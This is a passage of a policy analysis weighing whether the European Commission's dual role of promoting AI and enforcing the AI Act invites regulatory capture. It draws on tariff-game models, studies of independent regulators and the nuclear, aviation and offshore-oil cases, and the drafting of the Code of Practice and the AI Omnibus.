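An independent agency would also be at risk of capture, because it would hire from the same small pool of experts and deal with the same few companies. The dual mandate may still make capture easier, because a company can offer the Commission something legal that it badly wants, such as a large investment in a gigafactory. An official who accepted a job offer in return for silence would know that it was wrong, but one who was lenient with an important investor might see this as part of the job. Taking promotion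 away from an enforcer would also limit its scope, and *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1989) argues that limits on a regulator's tools and scope affect its incentive to side with interest groups.

### The tariff game

*The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority*, a March 2026 policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, applies the credibility argument to American trade threats. It describes a game in which the EU decides whether to enforce its digital rules against an American company, and the United States decides whether to impose tariffs.

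Enforcement brings the EU a benefit, B, and causes the United States a smaller loss, L. A trade war causes losses of D_EU for the EU and D_US for the United States. Bruegel assumes that the EU would lose more from a trade war than it gains from enforcement, so D_EU is larger than B. The numbers in the table are invented: B is 4, L is 3, D_EU is 10 and D_US is 6.

| | US imposes tariffs | US does not impose tariffs |
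|---|---|---|
| EU enforces | EU: B − D_EU = −6; US: −L − D_US = −9 | EU: B = 4; US: −L = −3 |
| EU does not enforce | EU: −D_EU = −10; US: −D_US = −6 | EU: 0; US: 0 |

Without threats, the EU enforces, because it gets −6 rather than −10 by enforcing if the United States imposes tariffs, and 4 rather than 0 if it does not. The United States is 6 better off without tariffs whatever the EU does, so it does not retaliate. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice.

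Now suppose that the United States credibly commits to impose tariffs if and only if the EU enforces. Enforcement gives the EU −6 and restraint gives it 0, so the EU does not enforce. The United States avoids its loss of 3 and never has to impose the tariffs.

Finally, suppose that the EU gives enforcement to an agency that its trade negotiators cannot instruct. The bottom row of the table disappears, because the EU can no longer choose to relent. The United States must now choose between a payoff of −9 with tariffs and −3 without them. Tariffs would only leave it worse off, so it should eventually stop retaliating, and the EU would get its payoff of 4. In a 2024 article for Bruegel, Mariniello called this strategy "burning the bridge", after armies that cut off their retreat so that the enemy knows they will fight.

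### What the tariff game assumes

The argument depends most on the United States giving up once its threats fail. That is hard to reconcile with the previous step, in which the United States could commit to tariffs that harmed it. If that commitment holds, the EU's payoff is −6, which is worse than if it relented. Bruegel accepts that threats would continue but expects retaliation to become harder to sustain.

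If the numbers above are yearly amounts, each year of trade war leaves the EU 6 worse off than relenting would, and each later year of peaceful enforcement leaves it 4 better off. As a rough estimate, a two-year trade war would be worthwhile only if at least three years of peaceful enforcement followed.

Bruegel itself gives a reason to doubt that the United States would stop quickly. The Trump administration's early 2025 tariffs on vehicles from Canada and Mexico hurt American manufacturers and raised car prices. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that such tariffs need congressional approval, but the administration can still retaliate under Section 301 of the Trade Act against foreign measures it considers discriminatory. It might also keep tariffs in place to warn other countries, a motive that a two-player game leaves out.

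Some supporters of retaliation do not expect it to change the decision that provoked it. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, accepts in *From Google Fines to French Wine* that a Section 301 investigation cannot reverse a Commission decision. It still considers retaliation probably defensible, because of how European regulation works politically.

Bruegel's example is Ofcom, Britain's independent communications regulator. In January 2026 the US State Department threatened Britain with retaliation after Ofcom began investigating the social network X. Bruegel calls the threat empty because the British government does not control Ofcom's investigations or fines. The case is a good illustration of how independence could protect a regulator from political pressure, but weak evidence that it does, because the US made the threat despite Ofcom's independence and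 Bruegel was writing only two months later.

The EU would also need no other way to relent, but it could still amend the law, cut the agency's budget or replace its head with someone more cautious. The AI Omnibus has already shown that the EU can soften the AI Act through legislation, so Washington could aim its threats at lawmakers instead. An agency would therefore only make relenting slower and more public.

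Even if all these assumptions hold, the game is about trade pressure, not promotion, so a Commission that had never funded a computing site would face the same temptation. A second goal does not always weaken enforcement either. In *Geopolitics and fines for breaches of the EU's Digital Markets Act*, Mariniello concludes from a simple model that a Commission that wants to minimise retaliation as well as deter infringements should impose higher fines, presumably because companies that fear large fines break the law less often and so give Washington fewer cases to retaliate over.

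### An enforcer with its own investments to protect

A small variant of the game can represent promotion. This variant is not a published model, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Enforcement against a company is again worth 4 to the public. The company has promised an investment worth 10 to the Commission's AI programme and may cancel it if the Commission enforces the law. Since few people notice accidents that do not happen, the Commission gets credit for only half of the public benefit, or 2. It does not enforce the law when the expected loss of investment is greater than 2.

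| Chance that the company cancels | Expected loss of investment | Public benefit of enforcement | Commission's choice | Choice of an enforcer that ignores investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4 | Enforces | Enforces |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | Holds back | Enforces |
| 50% | 5 | 4 | Holds back | Enforces |

If the chance of cancellation is 30%, the Commission is wrong to hold back even if safety and growth matter equally, because it gives up a benefit of 4 to avoid a loss of 3. If the chance is 50%, defenders of the dual mandate could argue that holding back was right. Critics could reply that Parliament and the member states already weighed safety against growth when they passed the AI Act, and that an enforcer should not do so again in each case. They could add that a company that knows how the Commission decides will exaggerate how likely it is to cancel.

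The critics' argument is more convincing for clear breaches, where the law gives the Commission little discretion. It is weaker for decisions such as whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawal is a last resort under the Act and the Commission judges when it is necessary.

A company is most likely to cancel before it signs a contract or if it has to withdraw a model, so the variant predicts leniency mainly in those cases. Promotion could also make the Commission too strict with foreign rivals of European firms, a risk that Bruegel takes seriously. Bruegel found that the phrase "protect European" appeared 48 times a year in Commission documents on digital policy and related areas from 2020 to 2025, up from four times a year in the previous two decades. This is weak evidence of protectionism, because the Commission has published much more about digital policy in recent years and the phrase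 could equally refer to protecting European consumers or children.

### What one body can do better

Tirole also asks whether one body can gather evidence fairly on both sides of a question. Suppose officials get credit only when their evidence changes policy, and a search on either side has a 60% chance of finding something. An official who looks only for evidence in favour of a technology changes policy 60% of the time. One who looks on both sides does twice the work but changes policy only 48% of the time, because exactly one search must succeed. If both succeed, the opposing findings cancel out. The official will therefore look on one side only, whereas two rival advocates would together cover both.

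But advocates also hide evidence that hurts their cause. A promotion department that learned a model was dangerous would have a reason to keep quiet, as would a safety agency that learned one of its restrictions was pointless. An impartial body would have more reason to report both. Tirole concedes that a single body can settle conflicts between goals more easily, while separate bodies need a referee, such as a prime minister. In the EU the obvious referee is the College of Commissioners, so an agency would gain little independence unless the law gave it the final say.

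A body with two roles could also weigh them openly. It could announce that it was leaving a flawed medical model on the market for six months because hospitals depended on it, and give its estimate of the risk. People could then argue with the decision. An agency whose only official goal is safety might make the same compromise but have to disguise it as a technical judgement. The Commission would have this advantage only if it published its reasons.

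Sharing information between tasks is a stronger advantage. Officials who enforce a law learn which parts of it do not work, and Bruegel notes that they usually help draft the next one. Officials in a separate agency might lose that influence over new laws, which could matter more than any case they brought. Loss of expertise is one of Bruegel's main reasons for not yet recommending an agency for the AI Act.

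Biber likewise warns that closely connected goals are often impossible to split between agencies. He suggests that a second agency could instead comment on the first one's decisions or block them. Blocking is more effective than commenting, but it leads to more disputes and lawsuits.

Elected politicians have some control over the Commission, since the European Parliament can force all the commissioners to resign. That is a very blunt way to correct a single decision about AI, but voters would have even less control over an independent agency. *The Politician and the Judge* (Maskin and Tirole, 2004) compares officials who must answer to voters with officials who need not. Bruegel uses this work to argue that an independent authority is more willing to take decisions that benefit society but anger a particular group. However, independence would also protect an agency that had the wrong priorities.

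An agency could also be too strict. In Tirole's example of the unfinished project, the finance ministry may reject projects that are well worth completing, because it ignores every benefit except revenue. He suggests making the ministry less strict by giving it a second goal, such as low consumer prices. An AI agency might need a duty to consider how a withdrawal would harm users. That would bring back a little of the dual mandate, although the legislature would decide how much.

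Other groups can capture a regulator too. Laffont and Tirole's model includes environmentalists, who Tirole says could gain if an agency hid evidence that a polluting project was worthwhile. Opponents of AI could similarly gain if a safety agency played down evidence that an AI model was safe.

A safety agency might be too cautious even without such pressure, because some of its mistakes would be more visible than others. People would blame it for approving a model that later caused a disaster, but if it kept a useful medical model off the market for a year, the patients who would have benefited might never find out.

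## Evidence from other regulators

Governments have created hundreds of independent regulators since the 1970s, and they have broken up several bodies that both promoted and regulated an industry. Most statistical studies of these regulators measure their independence from politicians, which is only part of the critics' case against the Commission. Evidence on combining the two roles comes from a large comparison of American agencies and from four well-known cases in nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil.

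### Independence on paper and in practice

The best statistical evidence for making an enforcer independent comes from competition authorities. In *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*, Koop and Hanretty (2018) compared these authorities in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They scored each authority's formal independence on 18 features of its legal design, such as how long board members serve and whether politicians can dismiss them. They measured quality by the one-to-five-star ratings of Global Competition Review, a trade publication that surveys lawyers, economists and others who deal with the authorities.

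An average authority had a 20% chance of earning at least four stars. If it moved into the top fifth for formal independence, its chance rose to just over 40%. These estimates control for staff numbers, legal powers and how well the country's government works overall. Hiring 100 more staff helped less than independence, even though half of the observations came from authorities with fewer than 100 competition staff. Authorities that had to send more plans, budgets and reports to politicians tended to get lower ratings, though this result was less robust.

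The ratings record what professionals think of an authority's work. Global Competition Review asks about investigations, legal reasoning and leadership, and deliberately leaves out whether markets became more competitive. For one early edition, only about one in seven of the experts it had identified responded. In a similar survey about the AI Act, lawyers might praise the AI Office's procedures even if dangerous models stayed on the market.

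Koop and Hanretty also left out authorities inside ministries, such as the antitrust division of the US Justice Department. They therefore compared more independent agencies with less independent ones, but not with departments like DG CONNECT. Global Competition Review has at times given its top rating to both the antitrust division and the Commission's own competition department. Some agencies are exceptions too. Germany's Federal Cartel Office rose from four stars to five despite having one of the lower scores for formal independence, while Turkey's authority had one of the higher scores and ended the period with three stars.

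Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, tested whether a more formally independent competition authority led to more foreign investment or lower consumer prices in 27 EU member states from 1993 to 2009. He included countries without an independent agency, scoring them as zero for independence. He found no significant effect on foreign investment or consumer prices.

That is weak evidence against independence, because both outcomes depend on many other things. Guidi himself points out that consumer prices result from billions of transactions, and cartels affect few of them. In his full model of foreign investment, even economic growth and interest rates had no detectable effect, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of independence.

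*Does Independence Affect Regulatory Performance?* finds that EU national competition authorities with more formal independence investigate more cases and issue more decisions. These counts are closer to an authority's daily work, but they are imperfect, since one decision against a multinational may matter more than twenty against small firms. Still, independence seems to affect what authorities do more than it affects the wider economy. Under the AI Act, it might lead to more investigations without a measurable fall in accidents.

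A regulator's independence in practice may matter more than its independence in law. *Competition authority independence, antitrust effectiveness, and institutions* (Ma, 2010) found that independence in practice, rather than on paper, was associated with more effective competition authorities. Bruegel cites Guidi as confirming this, but Guidi measured only formal independence and only suggested independence in practice as a possible explanation for his null result. Causation in Ma's data could also run the other way, since an authority that wins big cases may gain the standing to resist ministers.

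Hanretty and Koop (2012) explain in *Shall the law set them free?* that the usual argument for agencies depends on a chain of causes. Formal independence has to produce independence in practice, which has to change decisions, which have to change outcomes. A law that creates an AI agency would control only the first step, formal independence.

According to Bruegel, a 2022 review of the wider literature by Koop and Jordana found that studies of utility and financial regulators tended to show either a positive effect of independence or none. This is mildly encouraging for the critics, since some studies would probably have found harm if independence often made regulators worse. But a mixture of positive and null results is too weak to support Bruegel's claim that a digital authority would "greatly improve" enforcement.

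### Lobbying and enforcement

Companies may still influence a regulator that is independent of politicians. Lambert (2019), in *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, studied all commercial and savings banks in the United States and found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to take enforcement action against banks that lobbied than against similar banks that did not.

Lobbying banks also took more risks and performed worse than others, so regulators were probably not sparing them for good behaviour. To test whether lobbying itself reduced enforcement, Lambert used instrumental variables. This technique relies on a factor that makes a bank more likely to lobby but has no other connection with enforcement, and it fails if a hidden connection exists.

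A possible innocent explanation is that banks lobby partly to give regulators information, which could help a regulator with limited staff decide where an investigation would be most useful. The Cato Institute's *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions*, a brief based on Lambert's paper, concludes that capture fits the evidence better but that information may also play a part.

Bruegel uses Lambert's result to argue that political interference distorts enforcement and that an independent agency would help. But the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, two of the main American bank regulators, already have their own funding and leaders with fixed terms. If lobbying works on them, it could also work on an independent AI agency.

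Bruegel cites two studies of American merger reviews that raise the same problem. Fidrmuc and colleagues (2018) found that regulators were less likely to challenge or block a merger if the buyer had lobbied beforehand. Mehta and colleagues (2020) found that companies got more favourable reviews if they were based in the districts of powerful members of Congress who sat on committees overseeing antitrust. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that review mergers, is formally independent, but Congress sets its budget. An EU agency would similarly depend on the European Parliament and national governments for its powers and at least some of its money.

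### Agencies with several jobs

None of these studies tests what happens when a regulator also has other work. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) comes closest, comparing 144 US federal agencies. Carrigan used the scores that George W. Bush's budget office gave to almost every federal programme between 2002 and 2008. The scores ran from 0 to 100, and he took only the part that measured results. He counted an agency as mixed if it had at least one regulatory programme and at least one with a separate purpose, such as grants, loans or research.

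| Type of agency | Number of agencies | Average score for results |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other work | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored 9 points lower than the other agencies as a group, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. The gap grew slightly, to 9.5 points, when Carrigan allowed for the agencies' funding and political leanings. Most other combinations of work, such as research with grants, did not significantly lower an agency's score. Regulation seems hard to combine with other jobs.

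This supports the critics, but not quite in the way they would expect. Mixed agencies scored about the same on regulation (49.0) as on everything else (48.2). If other work crowded out regulation, they should have done badly at regulation and well at the rest. Agencies that spent a larger share of their money on regulation did no better or worse than the others.

Staff confusion about how their work serves their agency's goals may explain part of the gap in scores between mixed agencies and others. In surveys of federal employees, 29% of staff at mixed agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere. Carrigan found that this difference explained some of the gap, but most of it remained.

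Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) fits the critique better. It finds that agencies with more programmes perform worse, largely because they are more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the people and organisations they deal with. The AI Office has to take such stances when it both helps companies develop AI and investigates them.

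The scores are weak evidence about safety. They show whether an agency met goals it had set with the budget office, and an agency could meet modest goals while missing a grave danger. Politics may also have affected them. Agencies with a conservative reputation scored higher under Bush. The difference between the Labor Department and the more conservative Interior Department corresponded to about 11 points, more than the gap between mixed agencies and the others.

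Carrigan's category is also much wider than the dual mandate. An agency that regulates one industry and pays for research in another counts as mixed, although it has no reason to favour the companies it regulates. Congress may also be giving several jobs to agencies whose work is already difficult. If so, separating the jobs would not raise the scores by 9 points.

In *Structured to Fail?*, the book that grew out of the earlier work, Carrigan (2017) argues that one agency can still do better than two in some cases, because jobs with conflicting aims may need the same data and constant coordination. Putting them in separate units reduces the confusion but also makes it harder for the units to work together.

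### The problem with learning from disasters

The best-known dual-mandate regulators are famous because something went badly wrong. Suppose 40 regulators have a dual mandate and 40 do not, and four in each group fail to prevent a disaster. A history of disasters under dual mandates would include four failures, even though the dual mandate made no difference.

Critics blamed the Federal Reserve's failures in the 2008 financial crisis on its double role of supervising banks and setting interest rates. But Carrigan recounts a congressman's complaint that neither the Federal Reserve Bank of New York nor the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has no role in setting interest rates, had stopped the investment bank Lehman Brothers from hiding its debts. Congress left bank supervision with the Federal Reserve, which argued that its knowledge of individual banks helped it manage the economy.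 Congress also added a vice chair responsible for supervision and moved consumer protection into a new bureau.

### Nuclear power in the United States

This objection applies less to the 1974 split of the US Atomic Energy Commission, because no reactor disaster or accident inquiry prompted it. From 1954 the agency both promoted civilian nuclear power and licensed reactors. By the early 1970s critics, including scientists in government laboratories, doubted that its rules would prevent a meltdown or limit the harm from one. The split followed years of complaints that the promoter of nuclear power could not also judge its safety.

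Congress made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety and an energy research agency responsible for development. It did so partly because of the critics' complaints and partly because, after the 1973 oil crisis, the government wanted a single agency to develop all kinds of energy.

In March 1979, four years after the NRC opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter's commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, blamed poor training, confusing controls and the NRC. It found that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced its work. A valve had failed in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but the NRC had not made sure that other operators learned from it.

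The attitude probably survived in part because the NRC had inherited the old commission's regulatory staff. A new AI agency would probably inherit the AI Office's engineers. The NRC was an independent regulator, and Kemeny's commission responded to its failure by recommending that a single administrator, whom the president could dismiss, replace its five commissioners. This would have made the NRC less independent of the president. Carter kept the five commissioners but gave their chairman more power.

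Davis-Besse was a more direct test two decades later. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the plant to close by the end of the year so its owner could look for cracks, but they agreed to wait until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid. The NRC's own inspector general concluded that the decision to wait was largely driven by a wish to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC had by then gone more than 25 years without a promotional role, yet its staff still hesitated to issue an order that would have cost a company a lot of money. The AI Office might hesitate in the same way to withdraw a popular model.

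It is hard to tell from accidents whether the split made Americans safer. No accident at a US commercial reactor has killed a member of the public since 1974, but none had before then either. Better training and inspections after Three Mile Island probably improved safety, but they were a response to the accident more than a result of the split.

Critics now more often accuse the NRC of too much caution. It approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012, although rising costs and weak demand for electricity had already ended most orders. In 2024 Congress restored a little of the dual mandate it had abolished fifty years earlier, telling the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

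### Aviation

A 1958 law made the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responsible for both promoting civil aviation and keeping it safe. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Federal officials at first assured the public that the airline was safe, but the FAA grounded it five weeks later.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents but does not regulate airlines, blamed ValuJet, its maintenance contractor and the FAA. Oxygen generators had started the fire in the cargo hold, and the FAA had not required smoke detectors or fire-suppression equipment in holds of that type.

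Congress changed the FAA's mandate in October 1996, before the board had finished its investigation. It made safety the highest priority and deleted the word "promoting" from the FAA's aims, but it kept an instruction to encourage and develop civil aeronautics. It did not move any staff to another agency. The members of Congress who negotiated the final text said they did not expect the FAA's organisation or functions to change and mainly wanted to address the public perception of a conflict.

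American air travel became much safer over the next two decades. The new wording probably contributed little to this, because the FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions also began a joint safety programme in the late 1990s, and aircraft technology improved. Close cooperation with industry seems to have helped safety in this case.

It was also part of what went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. In 2020 the Democratic majority on the House of Representatives' transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's weak oversight. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. The committee also described cases in which FAA managers had overruled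 their own engineers after Boeing objected. Experts appointed by the transportation secretary judged the FAA less harshly and defended delegating certification work to manufacturers.

The 737 MAX is good evidence that taking promotion out of a regulator's mandate is not enough to make the regulator strict. It is much weaker evidence against giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies, since the FAA was never split that way. A new agency would also have faced other pressures that the FAA faced. Congress had repeatedly pushed the FAA to delegate more, Boeing was the only American maker of large airliners, and its engineers knew far more about the aircraft than the FAA did.

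### Offshore oil

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected royalties from them and enforced offshore safety rules. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and several million barrels of oil leaked into the sea.

A presidential commission put most of the blame on BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It also found that the MMS lacked the money and expertise to regulate deepwater drilling, and that the government had put oil revenue before safety. Carrigan quotes one of the commission's co-chairmen, who called the MMS "certainly outgunned and possibly captured".

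About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the MMS. He therefore chose the remedy long before the commission reported in January 2011. By October 2011 the department had separate offices for revenue, leasing and safety.

Carrigan studied the MMS in detail and doubts that its structure explains the failure. Most of the revenue staff worked near Denver, far from the Gulf, in a different division from the safety inspectors. He attributes the failure more to politicians and a public who wanted more drilling. But the leasing staff belonged to the same division as the inspectors, so his point about separation answers the complaint about revenue collection but not the one about leasing.

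The Interior Department also had a good reason to combine the work. Before 1982, one agency sold offshore leases while another supervised them and collected the royalties. Their disputes caused delays and backlogs, and oil companies took oil from public land without reporting it. An official commission estimated that poor royalty collection cost the government several hundred million dollars a year. The department created the MMS to solve these problems, and a House committee that had complained of "turf wars" supported the merger.

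The most notorious evidence of capture at the MMS has little to do with its dual mandate. The department's inspector general found that employees who sold the government's share of oil had accepted meals, trips and parties from oil companies. In Lake Charles, Louisiana, staff of the office that oversaw drilling had gone hunting and fishing with people from the industry. One employee explained that almost all the inspectors had worked for oil companies and had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and a separate safety agency would have hired there too.

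After the spill, Congress gave the new offices more money and inspectors, and the department tightened the rules on well design and on the equipment that seals a well in an emergency. These changes might have made drilling safer even if the department had not split up the MMS. There has been no comparable blowout since, but there had also been none in American waters in the MMS's 28 years before the spill.

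In 2016 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The Trump administration relaxed some of the new drilling rules in 2019. The bureau could not easily resist, because its director has no fixed term and answers to the interior secretary, who also oversees leasing. The presidential commission had recommended a safety agency with more protection from politics. Moving AI enforcement from DG CONNECT to another Commission department would similarly give it separate staff but leave it under the same political leaders.

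### Nuclear power in Japan

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) resembled the AI Office more than the American regulators did. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between promoting nuclear power and regulating it, as they may between promoting and regulating AI in the AI Office.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. It found that TEPCO and NISA, one of the regulators, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut all electricity at the plant. TEPCO had not protected the plant adequately, and NISA had not required it to.

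Of the four cases, this is the strongest evidence for the critics, because the regulator knew about the danger that later caused the disaster but failed to act. Even so, the dual mandate was probably not the only cause. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government from outside METI, had no industry to promote, but it also depended on the power companies for expertise. In the early 1990s it asked them to help explain why plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of electricity.

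In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. It is attached to the environment ministry, and METI has no authority over it. The law protects its five commissioners from political instruction and restricts staff moves back to ministries that promote nuclear power. The government later merged another safety body into it, adding several hundred technical staff. Japan therefore changed the regulator's independence, expertise and size within a few years.

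The new authority has been much stricter. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and by the end of 2024 only 14 had restarted under the new safety standards, partly because of court cases and local opposition. In November 2024 the authority refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the Tsuruga plant. NISA would probably not have made that decision. But the public had also turned against nuclear power after Fukushima, so even a regulator inside METI might have become more cautious.

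METI has kept some of its influence. In 2022 former METI officials filled the authority's three most senior staff posts under the commissioners, and it emerged that the authority's staff had held undisclosed meetings with METI about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. In February 2023 the commissioners approved new safety rules for older reactors by four votes to one, an unusual split. Parliament then moved the limit on a reactor's working life from the law that the authority enforces to one that METI administers.

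## How the Commission has written and revised the AI rules

The Commission can influence the AI rules long before it opens a case. It can propose changes to the AI Act, but the European Parliament and national governments must approve them. It can also shape the codes and guidelines that set out in detail what the Act requires of companies, and it doesn't need their approval to do so.

### Drafting the Code of Practice

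The AI Act sets out the duties of model providers in broad terms. Developers of the most capable models must, for example, "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 outside experts to chair the drafting of the Code instead of having its own officials write it. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former Dutch MEP Marietje Schaake. About 1,000 participants could comment in plenary sessions and workshops, according to Euronews (2025). The AI Office organised the process, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged whether the result was adequate.

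Model providers had better access, including separate workshops with the chairs, than other participants. Euronews reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages". Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleges that leading American companies also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. In the European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), a participant in the drafting called the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that others praised the procedure as inclusive but found it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

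The Commission had announced the provider workshops before drafting began. It argued that providers were the Code's main addressees and promised the other participants minutes. The AI Act also favours providers, since it lets the AI Office invite them to help draw up codes, while civil society groups "may support the process". Any regulator would have to ask developers which tests are feasible, but showing them a late draft that nobody else could see would be much harder to justify.

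The same two campaign groups also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman alleging that these firms had conflicts of interest. *GPAI Code of Conduct* (Table.Media, 2025) reports that the groups also accused the Commission of failing to respond to their concerns. An independent agency that hired the same consultancies would have the same problem.

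### What changed between the drafts

The first draft, in November 2024, treated six kinds of risk as systemic, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, the compulsory list had shrunk to four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. Companies could choose whether to assess other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. In a letter to Virkkunen that month, a group of MEPs called the narrowing of the Act's rules a "dangerous, undemocratic move" and said the text favoured Big Tech (ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025)).

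A legal argument for the shorter list was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most capable models, while much weaker AI systems can also discriminate. The final Code partly addressed the critics' objections. Companies that sign it must always assess the four listed risks and must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. But the company makes the first judgement about whether any of those other risks is systemic.

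Outside evaluation fared better in the drafting. The Act requires developers to test their most capable models but does not clearly require them to let outsiders do it. The third draft nevertheless required an independent assessment before release, with some exceptions. The final Code kept the requirement, but a developer can skip it if the new model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if a proper search finds no qualified evaluator. A developer that releases a slightly better model every few months might use the first exception often, so the requirement's effect depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets that exception.

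Some companies did not get what they wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper. Meta later refused to sign the final Code. The American government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, said that providers "obtained important concessions", but also that MEPs had secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

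The drafting process is decent evidence that companies influenced the Code, but much weaker evidence that the Commission's promotional role helped them, since an independent agency would have faced the same lobbying and needed the same technical advice. The Commission's priorities may still have mattered. Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) noted that the Code faced a difficult political situation because the Commission had turned towards competitiveness and simpler rules since the Act was adopted.

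### The AI Omnibus

When European companies asked for a two-year pause in summer 2025, Virkkunen signalled that she was open to delays. CFG reports that more than 40 experts, including the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, urged the Commission not to delay the rules, as did 52 civil society organisations. The Commission kept to its schedule for general-purpose models, but in November it proposed the AI Omnibus, which would delay the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or form part of a medical device.

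The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gave mainly practical reasons for a delay. The technical standards that companies needed were not ready, and many governments had not yet chosen their enforcement authorities. In March 2026, seven months after the deadline, the Commission's list of national contact points still covered only eight of the 27 member states, according to Marcelin. *The EU's Tech Regulation Paradox is Getting Harder to Ignore* (Scott, 2026) also mentions the missing standards, but adds that European leaders thought a delay was essential to create European rivals to OpenAI or DeepSeek.

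The Commission also justified the proposal as a way to promote AI, linking it to the "innovation-friendly" approach of its AI Continent Action Plan. It gathered some of its evidence through the consultation on its Apply AI strategy, in which it asked about problems with the rules. People who answer a consultation on using AI are probably more likely to complain about paperwork than about harm from AI. At a summit on competitiveness that autumn, von der Leyen called for "simplification and deregulation" and said the omnibus laws should set the example.

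The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no policy options worth comparing. This argument is hard to accept for a delay of up to 16 months, because a shorter delay was an obvious alternative. The Commission estimated that the proposal could save between €297 million and €433 million, and it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights.

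At about the same time, the European Ombudsman found maladministration by the Commission, which had not followed key parts of its own procedures when preparing several urgent legislative proposals. Those proposals concerned subjects other than AI, such as companies' sustainability reporting, so the finding suggests that the Commission was cutting corners generally rather than to help AI.

Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release. National governments approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July (White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started to apply. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

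| Change | Rule | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (originally August 2026) | Six months after the Commission decides that standards and other support are ready; December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Delayed | High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | Twelve months after the same decision; August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
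| Delayed | Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market (originally August 2026) | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Reduced | Companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | Governments and the Commission encourage training instead | Companies must support training but need not guarantee any level of knowledge |
| Reduced | Registration of systems in high-risk fields that the provider considers low-risk | No registration | Registration with less information |
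| Removed | Most direct AI Act duties for AI in machinery | No change | Equivalent requirements to move into machinery law by August 2028 |
| Added | Ban on AI systems for sexual images of real people without consent and for child abuse material | None | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
| Centralised | Supervision of systems built on a company's own model, and of AI in very large platforms and search engines | AI Office alone, with powers that the Commission would define | AI Office alone, with more exceptions and with powers set out in the law |

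Parliament and the governments corrected some of the most questionable parts of the Commission's proposal. It would have let the Commission, which also promotes AI, decide when standards were good enough for the high-risk rules to begin. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

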